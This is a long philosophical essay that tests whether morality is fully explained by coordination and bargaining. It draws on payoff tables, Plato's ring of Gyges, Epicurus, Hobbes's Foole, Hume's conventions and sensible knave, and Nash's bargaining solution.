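# Is morality fully explained by coordination among agents with divergent interests?

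## What the claim says and the ideas needed to test it

The coordination account of morality holds that moral rules solve problems among agents whose interests partly conflict, and that solving these problems is also what justifies the rules. On this view, a rule against theft has something in common with a rule about which side of the road to drive on, in that people with different aims, strength and knowledge all do better when everyone follows it. The idea is at least as old as Plato. Hobbes and Hume gave it its best-known early forms, and since the 1950s philosophers have restated it using game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what other people choose. Many critics accept that moral rules solve these problems but deny that this is all there is to morality.

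Two examples show where defenders and critics of the coordination account disagree. A grain merchant takes a customer's money and delivers short weight. A man who knows that nobody will ever find out torments a stray dog that is too weak to bite him. Most people condemn both. The coordination account can easily explain the verdict on the merchant. Buyers and sellers both lose if short weight becomes normal, so both have reason to want a rule against it and to shun whoever breaks it. But the dog had no bargain with the man, and it can neither reward his restraint nor punish his cruelty. Either the rule against tormenting it serves human cooperation indirectly, perhaps because people who torture dogs make dangerous neighbours, or the rule has another source, such as concern for the dog. People in online debates draw roughly this distinction between coordination and "do-gooding".

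### Four claims under one slogan

"Morality is coordination" can mean at least four things:

1. The origin claim: moral rules arose, and persist, because they solved problems of living together.
2. The content claim: morality requires what such solutions require, and nothing else.
3. The authority claim: each person has reason to obey because she does better under the rules than without them.
4. The truth claim: a statement such as "cheating is wrong" is true, when it is, because of facts about conventions or cooperation.

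According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Game Theory and Ethics* (2021), game theory has two uses in ethics, to explain and to justify. The origin claim is an explanation, the content and authority claims concern justification, and the truth claim belongs to metaethics, the study of what moral statements mean and what, if anything, makes them true. People often conflate these claims, which is a mistake because any of them can be true while another is false.

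Where no strong institution keeps public order, a group that avenges every slight may deter future ones, and theorists have explained some honour killings this way. The explanation may be correct, but hardly anyone infers that the killings are right. Other cruel or wasteful norms could persist too, since potentially any norm can become stable once enough members of a group are willing to punish departures from it. So the origin claim can be true of a rule while the content claim implies the wrong answer about it, or no answer.

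Eriksson (2022), in *Sharing with the vulnerable?*, describes a milder case of the same gap. She argues that self-interested contributors who bargained would leave out anyone who will always take more from the common pot than she adds. Yet evolution might still explain why people believe in sharing with her. Telling the permanently disabled from the temporarily ill takes attention and memory, so sharing with everybody may have been easier. Eriksson suggests this but does not measure the effort involved. If she is right, mutual benefit explains why people hold the belief but does not support it.

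The content claim can also hold where the authority claim fails. Two traders may both want a rule against cheating and agree to it, even though each would gain most by being the only one to break it. Their agreement settles what the rule is, but does not yet give a trader who could cheat unnoticed a reason to follow it.

On the truth claim, the philosopher Gilbert Harman holds that moral truths result from social convention, so a statement about infanticide may be true relative to one society's conventions and false relative to another's. Someone could agree with him and still think that many of those conventions began in conquest and benefited only the conquerors. It is also possible that humans evolved the capacity for moral judgement because it helped them cooperate, and now use it to discover truths that no convention made, much as they use evolved brains to do physics. The Stanford Encyclopedia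 of Philosophy's *Morality and Evolutionary Biology* gives the example of belief in equal human dignity, which people may hold because they have grasped that it is true. Whether such truths exist is disputed, so no metaethical conclusion follows directly from the biology.

### Why a motive evolved and what it aims at

A shopkeeper who is kind to customers because kindness brings them back has instrumental concern for them. He cares about their good because of what it brings him. Terminal concern is caring about another's good for its own sake. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Empirical Approaches to Altruism* illustrates the difference with a desire for coffee. Someone who wants an espresso and believes the best one is at a bar on Main Street comes to want to go to Main Street. The desire to go there is instrumental because it serves the desire for espresso. Some desires must be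 ultimate, meaning not held for the sake of another desire, because otherwise the reasoning would run in a circle or go on forever. Concern for another person is terminal when her well-being is the object of an ultimate desire.

That definition does not involve evolution. Biologists use "altruism" differently, to mean behaviour that lowers an organism's own fitness (roughly, how many descendants it will have) and raises the fitness of others. Even an organism with no mind can be altruistic in this sense. In a 1998 book, Elliott Sober and David Sloan Wilson pointed out that parents can be altruistic under the first definition without being altruistic in the biologist's sense. Natural selection might well give parents an ultimate desire for their children's welfare, since parents with that desire leave more descendants. Their care is not altruism in the biologist's sense, because it raises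 their own fitness, but they can want their child to be well without ever thinking about how many descendants they will have.

Even if care evolved because it was beneficial, it does not follow that people care in order to gain the benefit. Nor can an observer infer the motive from the conduct. Mother bears risk their lives for their cubs, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes in its essay on altruism, and one can call this altruism in a loose sense without implying that they act for the cubs' sake. A better test is to remove both the benefit and the belief in it, after which instrumental concern should fade but terminal concern should not.

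Gualtiero Piccinini and Armin Schulz (2019) think the source of a desire matters. If a person acquired an ultimate desire for others' good because having it brought rewards, they consider the desire slightly egoistic, though they still class it as "non-classical" altruism. Refuting egoism is also not enough to establish terminal concern. Bishop Butler observed in 1726 that revenge aims at another's harm and often not at one's own good. A wish to do one's duty aims at neither one's own welfare nor anyone else's, so a man might leave the stray dog in peace from duty and feel nothing for it.

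### Three games

A payoff table shows what each party gets from each pair of choices. In the tables here the first number is A's payoff and the second is B's, and higher is better. Driving is the easiest case:

| | B drives on the left | B drives on the right |
|---|---|---|
| A drives on the left | 1, 1 | 0, 0 |
| A drives on the right | 0, 0 | 1, 1 |

If two drivers both keep to the left, neither gains by switching alone, which makes the pattern an equilibrium. Both keeping to the right is another equilibrium, and neither driver prefers one to the other. A convention is an equilibrium that people follow because they expect others to, when another equilibrium was possible. David Lewis developed this analysis in 1969, and it is arguably still the received view in philosophy, according to *Convention for One Thought* (2026).

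Now let the two parties want different things. A and B would like to dine together, but A prefers Luigi's and B prefers Fabio's. The payoffs come from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Convention* (2007):

| | B goes to Luigi's | B goes to Fabio's |
|---|---|---|
| A goes to Luigi's | 2, 1 | 0, 0 |
| A goes to Fabio's | 0, 0 | 1, 2 |

The disagreement point is what each party gets if they reach no agreement, here 0 for each. The cooperative surplus is what each gains over that by following a shared rule, which at Luigi's is 2 for A and 1 for B. A rule meets the condition of mutual advantage when every party does better with it than without it. "Always Luigi's" meets this condition, as do "always Fabio's" and tossing a coin, which gives each of them 1.5 on average. Mutual advantage therefore rules out some arrangements but doesn't settle which of the others to choose, and that is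 what A and B will quarrel about.

The prisoner's dilemma has the opposite difficulty, since everyone can see which outcome both would prefer to the one they are heading for. Here it is as a trade in which each side can keep the bargain or cheat:

| | B keeps the bargain | B cheats |
|---|---|---|
| A keeps the bargain | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
| A cheats | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

Whatever B does, A gets one more by cheating, and the same goes for B. The only equilibrium is therefore for both to cheat, which gives them 1 each. If that is the disagreement point, honest trade would give each a surplus of 1, but they cannot reach it because honest trade is not an equilibrium.

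In a coordination problem, an agent's best act depends on what the others do. A single prisoner's dilemma is not a coordination problem, because cheating is best regardless. Now suppose that after each deal there is a chance *p* of another, and that traders deal honestly with anyone whose record is clean and cheat anyone who has cheated an honest partner. An honest trader's expected total is 2/(1 − *p*). A cheat gets 3 once and 1 in every later deal, for an expected total of 3 + *p*/(1 − *p*). Honesty does at least as well whenever *p* is at least one half. Universal cheating is still an equilibrium too, so the traders now have a coordination problem with a good solution and a bad one.

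### How values, power and information get in the way

Differences in values make agreement harder in the restaurant game, where every solution suits one diner better. They can also eliminate the surplus. If A's religion forbids the food at Fabio's and B's forbids the food at Luigi's, each may prefer an evening alone to the other's restaurant, leaving no shared dinner that benefits both. Similarly, parties who cannot agree about what counts as a benefit may have no rule that benefits them all.

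Power affects a bargain through the disagreement point, which is what each side gets if they fail to agree. Suppose A has a second friend, whose company is worth 1.5 to A on any evening when the plan with B falls through. Going to Fabio's with B, which is worth 1 to A, is now worse for A than no agreement, and the coin toss is no better than no agreement. A gains only from an arrangement that favours Luigi's, and B, who has nobody else, must accept it or eat alone. Game theorists call this a threat advantage. Whoever loses less from a breakdown can press for better terms, as A can here without having done anything to deserve them.

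Lack of information hurts even well-matched parties. If the two diners cannot see the same coin toss and must each randomise separately, their equilibrium has A going to Luigi's two times in three and B one time in three. They meet on only four evenings in nine, and each averages two thirds, less than the worse-off diner gets when both go to the same place every time. In repeated trade, the difficulty is knowing whom to trust. The calculation above assumed that every act of cheating becomes known. If only one in four does, honesty is worthwhile only when the chance of another deal is at least four in five. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on game theory raises this doubt about reputation in general, suggesting that the larger the community, the harder it may be to tell the guilty from the innocent.

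### Three ways of being powerless

In all of these games, both players have something to offer or withhold. The powerless are those who can neither benefit nor harm others enough to make a bargain with them worthwhile. Eriksson's discussion brings out three separate incapacities among them, though philosophers often speak of them as one group.

A person may be unable to make a net contribution, though almost everyone can contribute something. Three people produce 12 units of food and eat 4 each. If a fourth joins who can produce only 2, equal shares fall to 3.5, so the others would do better without her even though she adds to the total. A ramp or training may make her a net contributor, but on the logic of mutual advantage, the others have reason to pay for it only if they get the money back.

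A person may also be unable to threaten others. People contribute to one another by holding back as well as by producing. For example, two musicians with a thin wall between them each gain if the other stays silent at agreed hours. Someone too weak to steal, hurt or even annoy has no such restraint to offer. Being unable to threaten is different from being unproductive. A village of skilled weavers without weapons has plenty to contribute, but a stronger neighbour may find it easier to take the cloth than to trade for it, while a man who has never produced anything may still pose a threat because he can burn down a barn.

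The third incapacity is being unable to take part. Peter Vanderschraaf, whose book *Strategic Justice* (2019) is Eriksson's main subject, observes that some members of a society may have interests but be unable to pursue them or to limit their pursuit. A newborn baby or a person in a coma can neither keep a rule nor break it, so the punishments for violators and rewards for compliers that sustained honest trade cannot influence their behavior. This incapacity can also occur without the other two, as with an ox, which can pull a plough and gore the farmer but cannot make an agreement with anyone.

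### What "fully explained" would require

An explanation needs a target, and *When evolutionary game theory explains morality, what does it explain? (2000)* objects that evolutionary explanations tend to include very little about what morality is. The target could be the human capacity to judge that someone ought to do something, feelings such as guilt, particular judgements, or whole systems of norms, and explaining one of these does not explain the rest. Volkov, in *A Morality Evolutionary Game Theory Can Model*, answers the same charge by adopting a single conception of morality, which he calls epistemic emotionism, and building a model to fit it. This is a fair reply to the charge of vagueness, but it will not persuade anyone who thinks that morality is something else.

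For coordination to explain morality fully, all four claims would have to hold for the rules that protect the powerless as well as for the rules of trade and promising. Some defenders prefer to narrow the subject. Robert Sugden accepts duties to help the vulnerable but denies that they are duties of justice. He may well be right about justice, but the duties to help still need a source, and a theory of justice alone does not supply one.

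The payoffs also must not assume the moral attitudes that coordination is supposed to explain. Suppose cheating an honest partner would make a trader feel guilty enough to lower her payoff by more than 1. Cheating now brings her less than 2, so she keeps her word. This probably describes many honest people, but it explains her honesty by her guilt, and she feels guilty because she already thinks cheating is wrong. We could make the stray dog case fit the coordination account in the same way, by counting the man's pity for the dog among his payoffs. He would then prefer to leave the dog alone, but because of his pity rather than because of any coordination.

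If people make real sacrifices for those who cannot return the favor, even when they gain no reputation or other benefit, their concern seems to be an end in itself. That counts against the claim that advantage is the only reason people have to be moral. The origin claim could still be true, because care that evolved for children and allies may extend to strangers and dogs. To challenge the origin claim, a critic would need to find a widespread and lasting moral rule that never served cooperation and is not a by-product of anything that did.

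The content claim faces a harder test, because a single clear counterexample would refute it. Suppose two strong clans stop fighting and agree to enslave a third people, too weak to resist, and share their labour. Both clans gain, neither can do better by breaking the pact alone, and the third people, whose position was already hopeless, have nothing to bargain with. If the pact is wrong because of what it does to them, morality requires something that the clans' advantage does not. A defender of the claim has to show that one of the clans suffers a hidden loss, show that the enslaved people have some bargaining power, or accept that the pact wrongs nobody.

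## Justice as a bargain, from Plato to Hume

### Glaucon's compact and the ring of Gyges

In *Republic Book 2* (Paul Shorey's translation, 1969), Plato has Glaucon present the coordination account, though Glaucon says he does not believe it. Glaucon makes the best case he can against justice because he wants Socrates to defend it properly. He first sorts goods into three kinds: those people want for their own sake, such as harmless pleasures; those they want both for their own sake and for their results, such as health; and those that are unpleasant and accepted only for their results, such as medical treatment. Socrates puts justice in the second group, but Glaucon says most people put it in the third.

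He then reports a common story about where justice came from. By nature it is good to wrong others and bad to suffer wrong, and the harm of suffering it is greater than the gain from doing it. People who have tried both, and who lack the power to do wrong without suffering it, agree to give up both, though anyone who had that power would be mad to agree. That agreement is the beginning of law, and people call what the law commands "just". Justice is therefore a compromise between the best position, doing wrong with impunity, and the worst, suffering wrong with no means of revenge.

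Suppose, to use invented numbers, that a person gains 2 by wronging a neighbour and loses 3 when a neighbour wrongs him. If everyone does wrong, each gets −1, and if everyone refrains, each gets 0. A lone wrongdoer gets 2 and his victim gets −3. These payoffs form a prisoner's dilemma. Now suppose one man is so strong that his neighbours succeed in wronging him only with probability *q*. He expects 2 − 3*q* without the compact and gets 0 with it, so he gains from signing only if *q* is above two thirds. For any gain *g* and loss *l*, the threshold is *g*/*l*.

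Glaucon says nothing about people at the other extreme, who can suffer wrong but cannot do any. They have nothing to give up, so nobody gains by making an agreement with them. His compact is therefore among people who can do wrong but cannot avoid suffering it.

To show that people keep the compact unwillingly, Glaucon tells the story of a shepherd in Lydia, an ancestor of Gyges. The shepherd climbs into a chasm opened by an earthquake and finds a corpse wearing a gold ring. When he turns the ring's setting inward, he becomes invisible. He gets himself sent to court, where he seduces the queen, kills the king with her help and takes the throne. Glaucon says that if a just man and an unjust man each had such a ring, both would behave the same way. People would think a man who refused to use the ring a great fool, but they would praise him in front of each other for fear of being wronged themselves.

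Plato has Glaucon call this a "great proof", but it is a prediction supported only by a legend. Even if true, it would prove less than he suggests, because a man who robs the market when nobody can see him may still love his daughter for her own sake. The ring is a stronger objection to the authority claim, because if justice is a compromise that people accept out of weakness, anyone who stops being weak loses the reason to accept it.

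Glaucon ends by comparing two lives. The perfectly unjust man never gets caught and has the best reputation in the city, while the perfectly just man has the worst and is whipped and crucified. The just man must lose his good name because otherwise no one could tell whether he loved justice or the honours it brought him. Glaucon's brother Adeimantus adds that fathers who urge their sons to be just praise only the reputation it brings. He also imagines a clever young man who realizes he doesn't need a magic ring, because he can join a political club whose members help one another avoid detection.

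### Epicurus: those who cannot make a compact

Two generations later, Epicurus, in *Principal Doctrines*, accepted much of this story but not its admiration for the successful wrongdoer. He defines natural justice as "a covenant for mutual benefit, to not harm one another or be harmed". He says justice exists only as an agreement among people who meet at some time and place. On this view, a law that brings no mutual advantage to the members of a community is not just, whoever passed it, and a just law stops being just when circumstances change and it no longer brings that advantage.

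In his thirty-second doctrine, Epicurus limits justice to those able and willing to make a covenant, regardless of their strength. There is neither justice nor injustice towards animals that cannot make one, or towards peoples who "could not or would not" do so. A dangerous wolf is therefore outside justice, and so is a powerful nation that refuses to negotiate. On this view, a man who torments a stray dog does it no injustice, although Epicurus might still have thought badly of him for other reasons.

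Epicurus answers the ring of Gyges in the next few doctrines. Injustice is not bad in itself, he says, but it brings fear of the people whose job is to punish it. Even a wrongdoer who has escaped countless times cannot be sure, until he dies, that he will go on escaping, so he worries even if nobody ever finds him out. This argument is sensible for ordinary thieves, but it applies less well to Glaucon's shepherd, who knows that he is invisible. It also has less force for a man with strong nerves or a short time to live.

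Later Epicureans had a better reply. *The Origin of Justice* (Robitzsch 2024) quotes an inscription in which Diogenes of Oenoanda says that ordinary people are just, if they are just at all, because of the laws and penalties, while those who understand nature are just because they see desire, pain and death for what they are. Such people presumably want little that they could get by crime, so the ring would be of little use to them. *Social Contract in Epicureanism* describes the virtue of justice as an unfailing disposition to keep compacts, which brings a freedom from distress that no single kept promise can bring. This largely explains why a wise person would not cheat a partner, but a disposition to keep compacts does not protect anyone who is not party to one.

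The Roman poet Lucretius, who wrote about two hundred years after Epicurus, seems to include the weak in the bargain. In the fifth book of *On the Nature of Things*, the first humans live scattered and self-sufficient. Then they acquire huts, clothes and fire. Men and women settle down together, and their children's charm softens them. Neighbours begin to agree not to harm one another. They ask for protection for their women and children, indicating with cries and gestures that it is fair for everyone to pity the weak.

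Some commentators take the pity Lucretius describes as evidence of a compassion that does not depend on benefit. Robitzsch doubts this because he reads Lucretius as describing what the agreement requires, and the reason for that requirement could still be advantage. A community that does not harm its weaker members may be more stable, and a strong man may want to be safe if he is ever injured. Robitzsch adds that "the weak" may mean only the women and children just mentioned. He finds no requirement to include an infirm person who threatens nobody and belongs to nobody's household.

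*The Genealogy of Justice and Laws* (2022) defends the role of friendship in the origin of Epicurean justice. Critics find this role incoherent in a philosophy of pleasure, but the paper argues that they assume a sharp split between altruism and selfishness that the ancients did not make. In its account, laws and punishments came later, when friendly relations had weakened and people had forgotten how useful justice was. That may be right about the Epicureans, but it doesn't settle whether bargaining fully explains morality. In Lucretius's story, the fathers already care about their children when they start to negotiate. The bargain protects the children because someone strong is attached to them, and it did not create that attachment. An orphan with no such protector would have to rely on the neighbours feeling pity or standing to benefit.

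### Hobbes: from equality to the sovereign

Readers often compare the Epicurean compact with Thomas Hobbes's, though Robitzsch thinks Rousseau's is a closer match. In *Leviathan* (1651), Hobbes begins with the empirical claim that although people differ in strength, the weakest can kill the strongest, either by a secret plot or by joining with others in the same danger. He thinks people are even more equal in practical judgement, which comes from experience.

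In Hobbes's account, equal ability gives people equal hope of getting what they want. When two people want something they cannot both have, they become enemies. Fear then spreads the conflict, because someone who plants a field or builds a good house can expect others to band together and take it from him. It is therefore reasonable for him to master as many people as he can before they master him. A few people also enjoy conquest for its own sake, which forces those who would have been content with less to expand as well. Others fight over slights to their reputation. The argument requires only that some people are aggressive and that nobody can be sure who they are.

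The result is a war of every man against every man. Hobbes means a known readiness to fight rather than constant fighting, much as bad weather is a tendency to rain over many days. Nobody farms, builds or trades, because nobody can count on keeping the gains. To a reader who finds this too gloomy, Hobbes replies that the reader himself travels armed and locks his chests even in his own house, though there are laws and officers to protect him. Hobbes concedes that such a war never existed over the whole world, but claims, without offering evidence, that many people in America lived this way in his time.

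In this condition everyone has a right to everything, "even to one another's body", and nothing is unjust. But reason shows people rules for staying alive, which Hobbes calls laws of nature. The first is to seek peace where there is hope of getting it, and otherwise to use every advantage of war. The second is to give up the right to everything, provided others do too, and to keep only as much liberty against them as one would allow them against oneself. The third is to keep one's covenants, since otherwise the second accomplishes nothing. Injustice is breaking a covenant. The fourth law requires gratitude, and the fifth requires people to accommodate one another, because a man who clings to things that he doesn't need and others do will be cast out of society. Hobbes compares him to a stone that builders throw away because it is too irregular to use.

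These laws are not enough by themselves. Whoever performs his part first has no assurance that the other will follow, so a covenant of mutual trust is void as soon as either side reasonably suspects the other. "Covenants, without the sword, are but words," Hobbes writes. People therefore all agree with one another to hand over their power to one man or one assembly. In the trade game from the previous section, a trader got 1 more by cheating than by being honest, whatever the other did. If the sovereign punishes cheating with a penalty greater than 1, honesty becomes each trader's best choice in every case, and both get 2.

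### The Foole

Hobbes has his "Foole" raise Glaucon's question. The Foole accepts that covenants exist and that breaking them is called injustice, but he asks whether injustice might sometimes be reasonable, particularly when the gain is large enough that other people's anger can no longer harm the man who breaks his covenant. Hobbes answers only for cases where the other party has already kept its side of the covenant or where there is a power to enforce it.

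He answers first that an action is reasonable or unreasonable according to what the agent could foresee, so a lucky outcome doesn't make a breach wise if it tended towards the agent's destruction. Second, nobody can survive the state of war without allies. A man who breaks his covenant declares that he thinks it reasonable to deceive those who help him, and no group that understood this would take him in or keep him. If he survives, it is only through other people's mistakes, which he could not reasonably count on.

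Suppose that breaking an agreement brings a gain *b*, that others discover the breach with probability *d*, and that the cheat, if discovered, is expelled and loses *L*. Breaking the agreement is worthwhile when *b* is greater than *dL*. Hobbes in effect treats *L* as enormous, because an outcast dies, and denies that anyone can rely on *d* being small. If *L* is a thousand times *b*, a discovery risk of just over one in a thousand is enough to make the breach foolish.

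I think most readers will find this persuasive about treason but much less so about selling short weight. Communities do not usually let a man die for petty cheating, so *L* may be small. People also learn something from a breach only if they notice it. Hobbes's Foole speaks mainly "in his heart", and a man who keeps quiet and chooses his occasions well may never lose an ally. So the reply gives people a good reason to keep most of their important covenants, but that is not enough to support the authority claim.

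### When equality fails

Everything so far depends on the claim that anyone can be dangerous to anyone, and Hobbes himself says what follows if it is false. In *Of Common-Wealth*, the second part of *Leviathan*, he says that people gave up their natural right to rule over everyone because they could not enforce it. A man of "Power Irresistible" would have had no reason not to rule and defend himself and everyone else as he saw fit. Dominion, he says, belongs naturally to anyone whose power cannot be resisted. This is Glaucon's strong man, with *q* equal to zero, and Hobbes agrees that such a man has no reason to accept the bargain.

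Equality can also fail because some people are too weak while the rest remain evenly matched. The evenly matched still need peace with one another, so they covenant and set up a sovereign. They may make no covenant with the weak, and Hobbes says that where there has been no covenant "no action can be unjust", and that whatever is not unjust is just. In the earlier example of two clans who make peace and enslave a third people, the clans can wrong each other by breaking the pact, but by Hobbes's definition they do the third people no injustice. If the third people promise obedience in return for their lives, they are even worse off, because Hobbes holds that a covenant made from fear binds, so they are now obliged to obey. His example is a man who promises a ransom to an enemy and must pay it.

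Hobbes's remarks on children and animals fit this pattern. He says a father can gain sovereignty over his children, as a conqueror can over the defeated, because he is able to destroy them if they refuse to submit. Covenants with beasts are impossible, in his view, because beasts do not understand speech and cannot accept or transfer a right. He also leaves little room for unselfish concern. He recognises free gifts, but the motives he lists for giving include the hope of friendship, a reputation for charity, and relief from "the pain of compassion". He holds that every voluntary act aims at some good to the agent. On this account, someone might feed a starving stranger out of compassion, but he would do it to relieve his own discomfort.

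Hobbes can answer part of the difficulty. The weak can join forces, and a people that looks helpless may poison a well or revolt, so healthy adults are probably truly powerless less often than conquerors believe. But newborn babies and dogs cannot join forces with anyone.

### Hume's two stages

David Hume kept the idea that justice is a bargain but dropped the assumption that all concern for others is self-interest. His *Treatise of Human Nature* (1739–40) is a work of psychology that tries to explain why people have the moral feelings they have. In a 2021 article that uses Hume against Vanderschraaf, Sugden argues that Vanderschraaf overlooks this aim when he looks in Hume for a theory of what justice really is.

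According to Hume, saying that people are obliged to do something means that neglecting it displeases observers in a particular way. This easily explains some obligations. A father is naturally inclined to look after his children, and humane people help those who are suffering without needing a rule. When someone fails to do these things, others take it as a sign that he lacks ordinary human feeling, and they blame him. Hume calls benevolence, humanity and parental care natural virtues. They need no convention, because each act visibly benefits someone and observers share that person's pleasure through sympathy.

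Justice is harder to explain, because a single just act may do no good. Suppose a poor man repays a debt to a rich miser. The poor man had more use for the money, and nobody naturally sympathizes with the miser. Hume uses "justice" to mean three sets of rules, which protect people's possessions, let them transfer property by consent and require them to keep promises. He has to explain why anyone would obey these rules before thinking them moral, and then why people come to think them moral.

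Interest does the first job. People who live near one another find by repeated experience that they all do better when each leaves the others' possessions alone. No one has to promise anything. The rule develops gradually, as each person restrains himself in the expectation that the others will do likewise. Sugden restates the result as four conditions on a regularity of behaviour *R*:

1. All members of the group follow *R*.
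2. Each of them expects the rest to follow it.
3. As long as the rest follow it, each would rather follow it too.
4. Each would rather have the whole group follow *R* than have no rule at all for such situations.

*R* is a Humean convention if these conditions are common knowledge, meaning roughly that everyone has reason to believe them, has reason to believe that others do, and so on. The second and third conditions make *R* an equilibrium, and the fourth makes it mutually advantageous. All four can hold in a small village where households leave one another's crops alone, even if nobody thinks about morality.

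The fourth condition is less demanding than it looks, because it compares the rule with having no rule rather than with a fair one. Suppose armed riders take a tenth of every farmer's harvest and in return do not burn the farms. If plundering would involve some risk or effort for the riders, both sides may prefer the tribute to open plunder, and each may prefer to keep to it while the other does. This protection racket can then meet all four conditions.

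In the second stage, society has grown so large that each person's interest in the rules is remote, while the temptation to break them is close. But observers of a theft feel some of the victim's distress through sympathy and see that such acts harm the public. They disapprove, and eventually people call obedience to the rules a virtue. In Hume's words, self-interest first establishes justice, but "a sympathy with public interest is the source of the moral approbation". He thinks large societies also need governments, since disapproval alone may not keep everyone honest.

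Sugden thinks that a different condition, which he takes from David Lewis, explains the second stage better. The condition is that each person who follows the rule would rather have all the others follow it than have exactly one of them break it. A motorist who keeps left, for example, does not want to meet a driver who keeps right. When someone deliberately frustrates an expectation like that and harms another person by doing so, the victim resents it and so do bystanders. This can happen even if the rule is no better than having no rule, so people can feel morally bound by a convention that benefits none of them. Suppose custom obliges every family to bring expensive, useless presents to every wedding. Each family wants the others to keep bringing them and resents a guest who arrives with nothing, though they might all be better off if the custom had never started.

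### Creatures too weak to resist

Hume returned to the subject in his *Enquiry concerning the Principles of Morals* (1751) and tested the account on an extreme case. He imagined a rational species living among humans but so much weaker in body and mind that it could never resist them or make them "feel the effects of their resentment", however much it was provoked. He concluded that the laws of humanity would require humans to give these creatures "gentle usage", but that humans would not, properly speaking, be bound by justice towards them, and the creatures could have no rights or property against their masters.

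Hume's creatures are shut out because they cannot threaten anyone, although they may be useful, since Hume does not say that they can't work. They are also rational, so they might well understand an agreement, which should be enough to get them past Epicurus's test and Hobbes's remark about beasts. Their inability to threaten anyone is decisive under Sugden's conditions. Suppose the rule is "leave the creatures' food alone". Even if every other human kept it, a self-interested human would do better to take the food, because nothing would happen to him, so the third condition fails. The fourth also fails, because humans who care only about their own interest prefer having no such rule.

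Hume and Hobbes agree up to this point, but Hume adds that the creatures must be treated gently. Sugden argues that this is an obligation, not just a recommendation to be kind when one feels like it. Hume says that a rich man has a moral obligation to give part of his surplus to those in need, and he surely considered a father's duty to his children as strict as the duty to repay a debt. English parishes in Hume's time were legally required to support the destitute and paid for it with local taxes. Sugden suggests that Hume may have seen this as humanity written into law. Obligations of justice and of humanity would then differ in the feelings that cause them, but not necessarily in how binding they are.

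This seems right as a reading of the *Treatise*, though Sugden warns that the *Enquiry* partly differs from it. But this reading does not make the creatures in Hume's example safe. Justice requires a man to repay a creditor he dislikes, because the rule applies whatever he feels. If the creatures' masters grow callous or find gentle usage burdensome, the creatures have no right to appeal to. Observers may still blame the masters, but only if the observers' own sympathy extends to the creatures.

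Hume was uneasy about how Europeans had treated the native peoples of the Americas. He says the Europeans were tempted to imagine that they stood to these peoples as humans stand to the creatures in his example, and threw off all restraints "of justice, and even of humanity". So he believed that the settlers were unjust as well as cruel. Sugden notes that Hume says no more about the case, so it is hard to know how he would support the charge of injustice. One possible defence of it is that the settlers had their facts wrong, since the native peoples could resist and often did. But then the injustice depends on how well the native peoples could fight. If the Europeans' superiority had been as complete as they imagined, Hume could have accused them only of inhumanity, and many people will think that the victims' helplessness would have made the injustice worse.

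### The sensible knave, and how much of morality Hume explains

In the *Treatise* Hume claimed that even in a large society every act of injustice is against the agent's long-term interest, because it weakens the general practice. Sugden finds this surprising, since Hume saw clearly that a thousand neighbours will have trouble draining a shared meadow when each can leave the work to the rest. Hume may have changed his mind by the time of the *Enquiry*. There he introduces a "sensible knave" who thinks that a particular dishonest act will add considerably to his fortune without considerably damaging society, and Hume does not contradict the knave.

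The knave is more modest than Gyges's ancestor or the Foole. He has no magic ring and does not want a kingdom. He is glad the rules exist, keeps them most of the time and makes exceptions when it is safe. Hume can still explain why other people would condemn him if they knew. But once Hume has granted the knave's calculation, he cannot show that honesty pays in every case. The authority claim therefore fails for the knave, even if conventions explain where the rules of property came from and what they require.

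Vanderschraaf counts Hume among "the greatest justice-as-mutual-advantage theorists". The description is fair for justice in Hume's narrow sense, but not for morality as a whole. Hume thinks parental care, benevolence and relief of the poor would be moral obligations even without any convention. Property and promises do depend on a convention, but it supplies only a rule that people already have an interest in following. The rule becomes a moral one when sympathy makes observers care about the people a breach would hurt.

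A Humean observer would therefore condemn both the grain merchant and the man with the stray dog out of sympathy with whoever suffers. He needs to mention a convention about trade to explain why giving short weight is wrong, but to explain why the man's treatment of the dog is wrong, he needs only to have seen it.

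## Bargaining theory and moral rules, 1950 to 1977

Hume's conditions for a convention do not determine how much each party gets. Armed riders who take a tenth of every harvest can meet those conditions as easily as two honest neighbours. From 1950, game theorists tried to calculate the terms that rational people would settle on, and philosophers began to ask whether such terms could be just or only reflect what the strong can get.

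### Nash's solution

In *The Bargaining Problem*, Nash (1950) considers two people who could cooperate in several ways and asks how much each should expect to gain. He assumes that both are highly rational, bargain equally well and know each other's preferences. He measures those preferences by choices among gambles. If a woman values a bicycle as much as an even chance of a car or nothing, the bicycle lies halfway between nothing and the car on her scale. Such scales have no natural zero or unit. Nash therefore sets each person's zero at the disagreement point, which is the outcome if they fail to agree, and his result does not depend on comparing one person's units with the other's.

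He then places three conditions on the outcome:

1. The parties do not settle for an outcome if another would give both of them more.
2. If their situations are exactly alike, they gain equally.
3. If they would choose some outcome from a wide range of possibilities, they would also choose it from a narrower range that still includes it.

The only rule that satisfies all three conditions is to choose the outcome with the largest product of gains over the disagreement point. To prove it, Nash rescales each person's units so that this outcome gives each a gain of 1. No available outcome can then have gains that add up to more than 2, because if one did, some lottery between it and the first outcome would have a product above 1. All available outcomes therefore fit inside a larger, symmetrical set in which the two gains add up to at most 2. In that set the first two conditions select a gain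 of 1 each, and by the third condition the parties would choose the same outcome from the original set.

Nash illustrates the rule with two men who barter. Bill gives Jack a book, a whip, a ball and a bat, and gets a pen, a toy and a knife. On Nash's figures, Bill gains 12 and Jack gains 5, so the product of their gains is 60. If Bill kept the ball, the gains would be 14 and 4, and the product would fall to 56. Each man's gain is measured on a separate scale, so the figures do not show that Bill does better than Jack.

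The rule is easier to apply when the parties are dividing money. Suppose A and B can divide 100 pounds if they agree, and each values every additional pound equally. The product of their gains is largest when both gain the same amount, so each gets his disagreement payoff plus half of what remains after both disagreement payoffs are subtracted from the 100 pounds.

| A's disagreement payoff | B's disagreement payoff | Surplus to divide | A gets | B gets |
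|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 100 | 50 | 50 |
| 40 | 0 | 60 | 70 | 30 |
| 40 | −20 | 80 | 80 | 20 |
| 100 | 0 | 0 | 100 | 0 |

When A has another offer worth 40, his share rises to 70. If he can also do 20 pounds' worth of damage to B when talks fail, it rises to 80, although he never has to carry out the threat. If A can take the whole 100 by himself, B has nothing to offer him and gets nothing. Nash's first paper leaves out the case with damage because he assumes that neither person can affect the other's well-being without consent. His *Two-Person Cooperative Games*, also from 1950, covers such games more generally and derives a solution both from axioms and from a model of the negotiation.

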